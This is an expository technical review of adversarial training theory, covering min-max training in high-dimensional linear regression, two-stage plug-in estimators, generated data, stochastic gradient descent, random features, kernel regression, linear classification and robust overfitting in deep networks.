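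At a fixed radius, the general limit v/ε is also fixed, so the uniform bound makes the gap go to zero as (log d)/n → 0, even if θ0 isn't sparse. Min-max training under an ℓ∞ attack then approaches the lowest possible population adversarial risk, even with far more features than samples. But the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. In the simulated model with ε = 0.5 and n = 400, the leading term (v/ε)²√((log d)/n) is about 2 before constants, which is half the risk of predicting zero.

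Neither paper by Xie and Huo proves that the excess population adversarial risk at a fixed radius falls at the fast rate s log d/n. A proof would have to measure the error from θ* instead of θ0 and show that the empirical adversarial risk is sufficiently curved around θ*. Xing, Song and Cheng did this for ℓ2 attacks with an added ℓ1 penalty whose weight is fixed in advance. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the proof would also have to show that θ̂ does not reduce its penalty by fitting the noise.

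## Can the population risk be minimised without minimising the empirical one?

Penalties and specially shaped attacks keep the empirical adversarial risk as the objective and restrict which parameters can minimise it. In linear regression, the population adversarial risk has an explicit formula whose only unknowns are θ0, Σ and σ, so one can instead estimate these and minimise the formula.

### The two-stage estimator

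Xing, Zhang and Cheng do this for ℓ2 attacks. The first stage estimates θ0 and Σ by ordinary methods, with no adversary involved. The second stage puts the estimates θ̂0 and Σ̂ into the population formula and minimises it over θ. The minimiser has the same form as the robust optimum:

θ̂ = (Σ̂ + λ̂I)⁻¹Σ̂θ̂0

Only the number λ̂ is left to compute. It solves

λ = (ε² + εc0/q)/(1 + εc0q)

where q is the length of θ divided by the square root of its standard risk, both calculated from the estimates. A one-dimensional search finds the solution. Xing, Zhang and Cheng use error against xᵀθ0. For error against y, the first stage also has to estimate σ². (Equation 6 of the preprint, which displays the plug-in risk, has ‖θ‖² where ε²‖θ‖² belongs. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's equation for λ contains the ε².)

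Their Theorem 3 bounds the excess adversarial risk of θ̂ over the robust optimum, for all radii at once, by a constant times

‖θ̂0 − θ0‖ · ‖θ0‖ + ‖θ0‖² · √‖Σ̂ − Σ‖

where the norm of Σ̂ − Σ is its largest absolute eigenvalue. With least squares and the sample covariance matrix, the excess risk divided by v² goes to zero if d log n/n → 0. If θ0 is sparse and covariances decay with the distance between features, one can use the Lasso and a covariance estimator designed for such matrices. The requirement is then essentially s log d/n → 0. For d = 10,000, s = 10 and n = 2,000, d log n/n is 38 and s log d/n is 0.05.

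Xing, Zhang and Cheng acknowledge that the square root makes the bound loose. For the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², they prove rates of v²d/n without structure and sσ² log d/n + v²n^(−2α/(2α+1)) with structure, which agree with their minimax lower bounds.

### When plugging in prevents interpolation

The plug-in formula does not prevent interpolation by itself. Suppose n exceeds d, θ̂0 is the least-squares estimate and Σ̂ = XᵀX/n. The mean squared residual at any θ is then exactly

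‖θ − θ̂0‖²_Σ̂ + (mean squared residual at θ̂0)

If the last term also serves as the estimate of σ², the plug-in risk differs from the empirical adversarial risk only in using c0 times the root mean square residual instead of the mean absolute residual, so the two methods are nearly the same. When d exceeds n and θ̂0 is the minimum-norm interpolator, the estimated noise is zero and the plug-in method fails in the same way as min-max training. For isotropic features with d far above n, the plug-in method returns the interpolator at every radius up to about c0√(d/n).

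The two-stage method avoids overfitting because its first stage doesn't fit the noise. The second stage uses no labels, so no choice of θ can remove the estimated noise. If the plug-in risk includes a sound estimate of σ², its standard-risk part never falls below that estimate, whereas the mean squared residual on the training sample can fall to zero.

A separate first stage can also use a weaker penalty than min-max training. In the earlier example with 2,000 samples and 10,000 features, min-max training with an ℓ1 penalty of 0.5 had a population adversarial risk of 6.0, compared with 5.4 at the robust optimum. When the first stage trains without an attack, a Lasso penalty of about 0.21 excludes the irrelevant features just as reliably and shrinks the relevant coefficients less. If Σ is known to be I, the risk after the second stage is about 5.5, by an approximate calculation.

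### What the method assumes

The Gaussian assumption affects the population formula through c0, and an error in c0 has little effect on the risk. Dohmatob and Scetbon replace c0 with 1, which turns the formula into a perfect square, (√(standard risk) + ε‖θ‖)². For Gaussian data, this proxy is at most 2/(1 + c0) ≈ 1.11 times the true risk. It is an upper bound on the true risk for any distribution, by Ribeiro and Schön's inequality. Dohmatob and Scetbon use the proxy to build a two-stage estimator for arbitrary attack norms, and with unlimited data the estimator's risk is within 11% of the optimum.

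The covariance estimate is a more serious requirement. Xing, Zhang and Cheng test it separately by assuming that θ0 is known, with 300 features, 200 samples and ε = 2. When covariances decay with distance, the structured estimator reduces the excess adversarial risk from 0.085 to 0.049. When all features are correlated, the same estimator gives a risk of 4.88, compared with 2.06 for the plain sample covariance and 4.00 for using θ0 without a second stage. The harm from wrongly assuming a structure for Σ can therefore be much larger than the benefit when the assumption is correct.

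The main simulation has 300 features, 200 samples, σ = 1 and ten nonzero coefficients, each equal to 1/√10. The table gives the adversarial risk averaged over 500 repetitions, with error measured against xᵀθ0. Predicting zero gives a risk of 1.89.

| ε | Robust optimum | Least squares, Σ estimated | Least squares, Σ known | Lasso, Σ estimated | Lasso, Σ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.35 | 6.11 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
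| 1 | 0.78 | 1.58 | 2.71 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.37 |

The Lasso is better in every row. At ε = 0.5, the two-stage method with least squares is worse than predicting zero, as expected with more features than samples. In a second simulation, with 50 features, 300 samples and a dense θ0, the Lasso was better than least squares at ε = 0.5 but slightly worse at 0.8 and 0.9. The Lasso's penalty was tuned for unaltered data. Neither simulation includes min-max training, so they only compare first stages and don't show that two stages are better than one.

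Surprisingly, knowing Σ makes least squares much worse at small radii, probably because least squares errs most in the directions in which the sample happens to vary least. The sample covariance assigns those directions a small variance, so the second stage shrinks them strongly. The true covariance does not reflect where the estimate is wrong, so using it loses this correction.

### Inputs without labels

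Estimating Σ doesn't require labels, so unlabelled inputs can improve the second stage. With m of them added to n labelled samples, Xing, Zhang and Cheng show that the rate without structure becomes the larger of

dσ²/n and dR²/(n + m)

where R is the bound on ‖θ0‖. Only the covariance term shrinks. With d = 50, n = 300 and σ = R = 1, both terms are 0.17. Another 2,700 inputs reduce the covariance term to 0.017, but the label-noise term stays at 0.17, so further inputs are of almost no use.

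Knowing Σ is equivalent to having unlimited unlabelled data, so the Lasso columns above show how much there is to gain from such data. Knowing Σ removes 13% of the excess risk at ε = 0.5, 41% at ε = 1 and 63% at ε = 2. At ε = 0.5, the robust optimum for this error is θ0, which doesn't depend on Σ. As the attack gets stronger, the optimum depends more on which directions have little variance.

### Generated labels

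Another approach labels the extra inputs with predictions from a model trained on the real data, then runs min-max training on the enlarged sample. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) analyses a version with isotropic Gaussian features and d/n fixed, where n is the number of real labelled samples. The first stage fits θ̂0 by ridge regression with penalty μ. The second stage runs min-max training on generated points only, each with the pseudo-label xᵀθ̂0 plus fresh noise of variance σ², which Xing assumes is known.

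Xing assumes infinitely many generated points. Interpolation is then impossible, and the second stage minimises the population formula with θ̂0 in place of θ0. The result is the two-stage estimator with an exact Σ.

The risk depends on two averages over the eigenvalues κ of XᵀX/n: m, the average of 1/(κ + μ), and m₂, the average of 1/(κ + μ)². Writing γ for d/n, the first has the limit

m = [√((1 − γ + μ)² + 4γμ) − (1 − γ + μ)]/(2γμ)

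and m₂ is minus the derivative of m with respect to μ. Theorem 1 then gives

‖θ̂0 − θ0‖² → μ²‖θ0‖²m₂ + σ²γ(m − μm₂)

‖θ̂0‖² → ‖θ0‖²(1 − 2μm + μ²m₂) + σ²γ(m − μm₂)

Because Σ = I, the second stage only multiplies θ̂0 by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on ε, σ and ‖θ̂0‖. The direction of the estimate therefore comes entirely from the real labels. Even with unlimited generated data, an error that depends on d/n remains.

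The next table applies these formulas to the running example (‖θ0‖ = σ = 1, ε = 0.5), where predicting zero has a risk of 2.00. The min-max column repeats the values for training on the real data at the test radius. The last column uses μ = σ²d/(n‖θ0‖²), the best penalty for unaltered data.

| Real samples per feature | Min-max training | Generated data, no ridge penalty | Generated data, ridge penalty |
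|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.20 | 2.88 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 3.32 | unbounded | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.82 |

Without a ridge penalty, the method inherits the double descent of its first stage. It is worse than min-max training at two samples per feature. It is better when features outnumber samples, which Xing also found in simulations with 100 samples and ε = 0.3. With the penalty, it is better in every row. Most of that improvement doesn't require generated data, though, because min-max training on the real data alone comes within about 0.01 of the last column if one tunes its training radius.

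The best ridge penalty for this purpose is larger than the best one for unaltered data. The second stage uses θ̂0 as if it were the true parameter, so the first stage has to shrink the estimate more. In Xing's simulation with 50 samples, 200 features and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the best penalty was near zero without an attack, about 1 at ε = 0.3 and about 3 at ε = 0.5.

Xing also derives a shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the adversarial risk without refitting the model for every sample. At ε = 0.3, tuning with this shortcut gave a risk of 0.89, the same as tuning for unaltered data. At ε = 0.7, it gave 1.03, compared with 1.11 when tuning for unaltered data. Both risks at ε = 0.7 are worse than that of predicting zero, which is 1.01 here.

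In *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing (2025) builds on the linear analysis to study two-layer neural networks. The first stage is again high-dimensional, and the second has many more samples than features.

### Using each sample once

Unlike the two-stage methods, the stochastic gradient descent that Sabelli analyses doesn't need a formula for the population risk. Each step draws a fresh pair (x, y), computes the worst change to x exactly, and moves θ against the gradient of half the resulting loss, with step size h/d.

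The equations for the risk in high dimension follow θ along the eigenvectors of Σ. Let κⱼ be the variance of the features along the j-th eigenvector of Σ, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be the components of θ and θ0 in that direction. Let t be the number of steps divided by d, which is also the number of samples used per feature. For squared loss and a single Gaussian population, Sabelli's equations amount to

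d(aⱼbⱼ)/dt = −h(1 + εc0q) · [(κⱼ + λ)aⱼbⱼ − κⱼbⱼ²]

d(aⱼ²)/dt = −2h(1 + εc0q) · [(κⱼ + λ)aⱼ² − κⱼaⱼbⱼ] + (h²/d)κⱼ · (population adversarial risk)

Here q and λ are defined as in the two-stage estimator, but at the current θ and with σ² included in the standard risk. The last term is the accumulated randomness of the individual steps. The products aⱼ² and aⱼbⱼ determine the standard risk and the length of θ, which in turn determine q, λ and the adversarial risk, so the system is closed. Over any fixed range of t, the actual risk stays within order d^(−c) of the solution, for every c below 1/2, with probability quickly approaching 1 as d grows.

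Ridge regression with penalty λ would produce the same bracketed terms. The attack therefore acts as a ridge penalty that changes during training, and it multiplies the step size by 1 + εc0q. When θ is short and predicts badly, q is small and the penalty is large. In the running example, λ is about 5.7 when θ has length 0.1 and still points in an uninformative direction, and 0.93 at the robust optimum.

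The equivalence isn't exact, because the randomness of the steps differs. The attack adds a term ε²‖θ‖² to this randomness, while ridge regression with the same schedule adds c0²ε²‖θ‖². Sabelli proves that if the standard risks and squared lengths of the two methods remain bounded above and away from zero, they stay within a constant times ε² of each other over a fixed range of t. The constant doesn't depend on d.

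In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant step moves θ steadily closer to θ0, because every sample's residual, and therefore its gradient, is zero at θ0. Sabelli shows that under an attack, no constant step guarantees steady progress towards the robust optimum θ*. The worst-case loss of an individual sample has a nonzero gradient even at θ*, and these gradients cancel only on average. Once θ is close enough to θ*, a step of any fixed size will therefore move it away again. The step size that brings θ closest to θ* shrinks to zero as θ approaches θ*, but computing it requires knowing θ*.

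With a constant step, θ eventually fluctuates around a fixed point. If q converges, the average position of θ converges to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ0, with λ evaluated at the limit of q. Simulations support the assumption that q converges. For data without label noise, Sabelli derives an equation for the limit of q and shows that its solution is unique unless the attack is extremely strong, with ε above about 109 times the square root of the smallest nonzero κⱼ. As h goes to zero, the fixed point approaches the robust optimum.

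Solving the equations for the running example with label noise added shows that a constant step keeps the adversarial risk above the optimal 1.76. For h = 0.1, θ settles at 0.54 θ0 plus a random error of squared length 0.04, and the risk is 1.85. For h = 0.5, the risk is about 2.4, which is worse than predicting zero.

Single-pass training has no fixed training set to interpolate, but each step uses a new sample. With h = 0.1 and a start close to zero, the equations give a population risk of 2.03 after half a sample per feature, 2.01 after one, 1.98 after two and 1.87 after ten. The first value is much lower than the 4.20 of min-max training with the same amount of data, but only because θ has barely moved from zero. After ten samples per feature, the single pass is slightly worse than min-max training, which reaches 1.84 by reusing its data. A better schedule of step sizes could improve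 these figures, but the information about θ0 in the samples would still limit the result.

### Stopping ordinary training early

Gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss can also find a robust parameter on its way to θ0. Dohmatob and Scetbon study its path with unlimited data, in the limit of small steps. Starting from zero, the parameter at time t is

θ(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ))θ0

By time t, gradient descent has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−tκ) of the weight in a direction with variance κ. Ridge regression with penalty 1/t recovers tκ/(1 + tκ), and gradient descent's fraction is at most 30% larger. Since the robust optimum for ℓ2 attacks is a ridge solution, some point on the gradient descent path should be nearly as good. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that for every attack radius, the best stopping time gives an adversarial risk, measured against xᵀθ0, of at most 1.69 times the minimum. When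 Σ = I, the path is a straight line from zero to θ0 that contains the robust optimum, so the best stopping time attains the minimum.

This guarantee depends on the attack norm. One counterexample has two uncorrelated features of variance 1 and θ0 = (1/√m, 1). The adversary can move the first feature by up to ε√m but the second by only up to ε/√m. A robust model drops the first feature, which adds little to the prediction and is easy to attack. Gradient descent learns both features at the same relative speed and never passes near such a model. For m = 100 and ε = 1, the parameter (0, 1) has a risk of 0.04, while the best point on the path has a risk of 0.91. The ratio between the two risks grows without limit as m increases.

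Rescaling the features to match the attack, so that training fits easily attacked features more slowly, restores the factor of 1.69 for every attack whose allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid. A suitable rescaling also works for ℓp attacks if the features are uncorrelated, but Dohmatob and Scetbon show that the approach can fail for general norms and covariances.

With limited data, the path leads to the least-squares estimate or the minimum-norm interpolator instead of θ0. In the earlier example with 20 samples and 1,000 features, no point on the path was much better than zero. If there are enough samples for some point on the path to be useful, held-out data can identify it.

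## Do the linear results carry over to classifiers and neural networks?

In linear regression, the attack affects the loss only through ε‖θ‖, which is the same at every input. For a nonlinear model f and a small attack, the corresponding quantity is roughly ε times the length of the gradient of f with respect to the input. That length can vary from input to input, and the linear results carry over best to models where it is nearly constant.

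### Two-layer networks that stay close to linear

Xing and colleagues extend their interpolation result to a network with h hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√h) Σ aⱼ φ(xᵀθⱼ)

Here the activation φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The output weights aⱼ stay fixed, and training adjusts only the vectors θⱼ. The labels still come from the linear model.

Their Theorem 6 reaches the same conclusion as the linear theorem but adds these conditions:

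- The activation is smooth, equals zero at zero and has a nonzero slope there.
- The output weights are bounded and all of comparable size.
- The network is very wide. With output weights of order 1, h has to be much larger than both d²v² log²n and dnv² log⁴n.
- The vectors θⱼ start at zero or at random values that shrink as h grows. They must be small enough to remain negligible even if every training step amplifies them.

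In the earlier example with 20 samples and 1,000 features, the width condition requires far more than 100 million hidden units. (The theorem also asks for log n · √(d/n) → ∞, which holds even for d = n, where the interpolator's risk does not tend to v². The linear theorem's condition, log n · √(n/d) → 0, is presumably what they meant.)

Under these conditions, the network behaves almost like a linear model with parameter (φ′(0)/√h) Σ aⱼθⱼ. With so many hidden units, each θⱼ only needs a length of order 1/√h, and for such small inputs the activation is close to its tangent at zero. The same approximation shows that, with few features, the trained network attains the minimal adversarial risk of linear regression.

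Theorem 7 covers the ReLU activation max(t, 0), which is not differentiable at zero. It assumes that the weights θⱼ start at exactly zero, that there are no bias terms, and that the positive output weights aⱼ have the same sum of squares as the negative ones. The equal sums keep the network linear at first. After one step, every θⱼ is aⱼ times a common vector u, provided ReLU is assigned a positive slope at zero (otherwise training never starts). Units with positive aⱼ then respond where xᵀu is positive, and units with negative aⱼ respond where it is negative. The network has the same slope on both sides because the sums of squares are equal.

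So the theorems show that the failure isn't peculiar to the linear parametrisation. They say little about networks that use their nonlinearity.

### More parameters with the same inputs

In linear regression, the number of parameters equals the number of input features. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, vary the two numbers separately by using random features regression. This model is a two-layer network with N hidden units, whose first-layer vectors wⱼ are fixed random unit vectors. Training chooses only the N output weights, denoted here by θ. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, the labels are linear in the inputs, and n, d and N grow in proportion.

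A fixed ℓ2 attack typically changes each wⱼᵀx by only about ε/√d, so within reach of the attack the network is nearly linear, and the worst loss is close to (|r| + ε · gradient length)². Their activation is ReLU shifted to have mean zero. For this activation, an approximate calculation gives the squared gradient length at a new point as

¼‖Wᵀθ‖² + ¼‖θ‖²

where W stacks the vectors wⱼ as rows. The first term belongs to the linear part of the network, ½Wᵀθ, which can approximate θ0. The second comes from the nonlinear part, which can't help to predict a linear label but can fit noise. With three samples per input feature, a linear model can't fit every label exactly. A random features model can once N exceeds n, and the attack then exploits the weights it used to do so.

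With ‖θ0‖ = 1 and n = 3d, Hassani and Javanmard report these patterns as N/n grows:

- Without an attack, the risk shows double descent, with a peak at N = n and its lowest value at infinitely many hidden units.
- With noiseless labels and a radius of up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite N above n and rises afterwards. With a noise variance of 0.5, this happens for radii up to 0.05.
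- At a radius of 1 or more, the risk rises to a peak somewhere above N = n and then falls, but never below 1 + σ², the risk of predicting zero.

With more data per input dimension, extra parameters increase the risk even under weak attacks. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and n = 100d, the risk increases with N over the whole plotted range. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 agree closely with the theory.

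The comparison with the zero model depends partly on the training radius, which here equals the test radius. Training with a large enough radius returns the zero model, so the best risk with a tuned radius can't exceed the zero model's risk of 1 + σ². The curves are strong evidence that parameters alone can cause the failure, but they probably overstate how much damage is unavoidable.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, question whether this result matters in practice. On image data, random features classifiers that approximate a Gaussian kernel became steadily more robust as the number of features grew. They suspect that the assumption of isotropic inputs makes the theory pessimistic. This is plausible because images vary much more in some directions than in others, and the linear theory also gives milder results for such data. But the experiment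 doesn't contradict Hassani and Javanmard's theorem, because the theorem describes min-max training for regression and Yadav and colleagues trained these classifiers without an adversary.

### Kernel regression

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression fits a function that is linear in a possibly infinite list of features Φ(x), where k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). With a Gaussian kernel, it can fit any labels exactly as long as the inputs are distinct, even if each input is a single number.

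Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary change Φ(x) instead of x, by any vector of length at most δ. The worst loss is then

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises. This is the linear formula again, so the algebra of the gap carries over unchanged. So does the derivation of the interpolation threshold, with the matrix of kernel values between training points in place of XXᵀ. If the kernel treats the training points as nearly unrelated and k(x, x) = 1, the threshold is about 1/√(2n log n), or 0.03 for 100 samples. The radius that Ribeiro and colleagues recommend for unaltered data is proportional to 1/√n, so in this case it lies above the threshold for large n.

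An attack that can change the features by a given amount is at least as strong as one that can change the inputs by some corresponding amount. For the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), a feature radius of δ covers all input changes of length up to √(log(2/(2 − δ²))/γ), which is 0.07 for δ = 0.1 and γ = 1. The paper's table has δ where δ² belongs, which overstates this length. The paper's error bounds, like those for sparse linear regression, apply to unaltered training inputs and do not bound the population adversarial risk.

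They did measure performance under attack, on a data set about abalone shellfish. The table gives test R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average label.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, tuned on unaltered data | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Min-max on inputs, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
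| Min-max on inputs, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Min-max on features, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Min-max on features, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Min-max training on the inputs produced models that were hardly more robust than ridge regression, even against the type of attack used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that feature attacks are easier to optimise.

Another possible reason matters for all flexible models. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so a penalty on its sensitivity at the training points also limits its sensitivity at new ones. A flexible model can be flat near the training points and steep elsewhere. If the balls of radius ε around the training inputs don't overlap, such a model can take the value yᵢ on the whole ball around xᵢ. Its empirical adversarial risk is then exactly zero, whereas a linear model's is at least ε²‖θ‖². The penalty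 on ‖f‖ guards against this kind of fit because it applies to the whole function.

### Linear classification

A linear classifier predicts the sign of xᵀθ, so multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change its predictions. Shrinkage was important in regression, but here it has no effect unless it also changes the direction of θ.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, split the robust error into the standard error and a boundary error. The boundary error is the share of points that the classifier gets right but the adversary can push across the decision boundary. The adversary can do this when |xᵀθ| is below ε‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is again the dual norm. For isotropic Gaussian features and noiseless labels, the standard error is the angle between θ and θ0 divided by π.

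Under an ℓ2 attack on such data, the share of points within ε of the decision boundary is the same for every θ, for example 38% at ε = 0.5, so θ0 is the best direction with or without an attack. Accuracy and robustness can conflict only if features differ in variance or in how easily the adversary can change them. Tanner and colleagues therefore divide the features into blocks that differ in variance, relevance to the label and exposure to the attack. They define a block's usefulness as the average of yxᵀθ0 over its features, and its robustness as the same average after the worst attack.

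For example, suppose two features each have variance 1 and contribute equally to the label, so each has a usefulness of 0.40. If the adversary can shift the first by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 0.1, with combined shifts limited to an ellipse, the first has a robustness of 0.05 and the second 0.33.

| Weights on the two features | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 and 0.71 (the true direction) | 0% | 28% |
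| 0.42 and 0.91 | 11% | 22% |

Moving weight away from the exposed feature makes the classifier more robust and less accurate. Changing the weights in other directions can improve robustness without reducing accuracy, as Tanner and colleagues also find in their model. In the simplest case, a feature has no influence on the label and is uncorrelated with the others, so removing its weight reduces both standard and adversarial error. Tanner and colleagues find that protecting all features uniformly during training is an effective defence.

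With limited data, the choice of penalty also matters. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* derives limits for min-max training with an added penalty, where the two errors depend on only three properties of the trained parameter: its alignment with θ0, the variance of its predictions and its dual norm. Under ℓ∞ attacks, a tuned ℓ1 penalty, which matches the dual norm, does better than a tuned ℓ2 penalty when samples are scarce and the attack is strong. The plotted difference in robust error ranges from about 4 percentage points in favour of ℓ2 to about 10 points in favour of ℓ1. At n = d, the best penalty exponent falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack gets stronger.

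The ℓ1 penalty has an advantage because it is the only penalty with which the boundary error tends to zero as n/d tends to zero. An ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by ε‖θ‖₁, and this shift is smallest relative to the score's standard deviation, ‖θ‖₂, when θ puts its weight on few features. When n/d is near zero, however, the standard classification error is close to one half, so the classifier is robust but hardly better than guessing.

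Vilucchio and colleagues consider only attacks that leave the true score unchanged, as Donhauser and colleagues did for regression. With noiseless labels, the error under such an ℓ2 attack of radius ε equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller radius ε sin φ, where φ is the angle between θ and θ0. An angle of 30 degrees therefore halves the effective radius. In their hidden-variable model, extra parameters can improve overall robustness while making the classifier more vulnerable on some subsets of inputs. Whether overparametrisation hurts therefore depends on both the error measure and the amount of data.

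### Robust overfitting in deep networks

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described how a deep network's accuracy on attacked test images peaks during adversarial training and then declines, while its error on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ attacks, where it is mild at a radius of 2/255 and more severe at larger radii up to 8/255. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls high test error despite low robust training error a persistent challenge.

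Xing and colleagues distinguish their interpolation effect, which they attribute to the high dimension of the input, from Rice and colleagues' overfitting, which they attribute to the large number of parameters in a deep network. The size of CIFAR-10 supports this distinction, because the dataset has about 16 training images per input value, and ten samples per feature were enough to make the gap small in the isotropic linear example.

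However, the two explanations are more similar than they seem. In linear regression, the number of parameters equals the input dimension. In the random features model, surplus parameters do similar harm when the input dimension is well below the sample size. In both cases, the model has enough parameters to fit noise.

Linear models and deep networks differ more in how robustness changes during training. Stopping early barely helps a linear model with far more features than samples, whereas a deep network first becomes robust and then loses some of that robustness. Linear regression with a few samples per feature is a better comparison for deep networks, because a moderate penalty there gives a much lower risk than least squares.

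*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that accuracy on unaltered images remains stable while robustness declines. In isotropic regression, by contrast, fitting the noise raises both standard and adversarial risk. The earlier example with one hidden variable matches the pattern in images better, because its interpolator predicted unaltered data about as well as ridge regression but was clearly less robust. Benign overfitting is therefore a more promising linear analogue of robust overfitting than the limit d/n → ∞, though no theorem in either setting covers a deep network that learns its own features.

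Remedies from the linear theory have had some success in deep networks. An ℓ1 penalty brought gains, and Xing and colleagues found that their smoothed attack raised a residual network's accuracy slightly on attacked CIFAR-10 images and clearly on unaltered ones. But these remedies may work for reasons other than those the theory gives.

More training data should help under either explanation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes adversarial training on large numbers of images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as arguably the most effective approach so far. Higher final robustness doesn't prove that overfitting has stopped, because accuracy can peak higher and still decline afterwards. If Xing's linear analysis of generated data carries over, enough generated images should make the late decline fade. The generator's errors would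 remain, because it learns from the same 50,000 images.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) also separates the two sources of error. It uses a diffusion model to approximate the distribution of prompts and responses. When Llama3-8B was trained on this generated data without a search for worst-case changes, Inpainting attacks succeeded only 23% of the time, but the model remained vulnerable to other types of attack. Adding the search made the model highly robust to both. Training therefore needed both a good approximation of the population and a strong adversary at each point.
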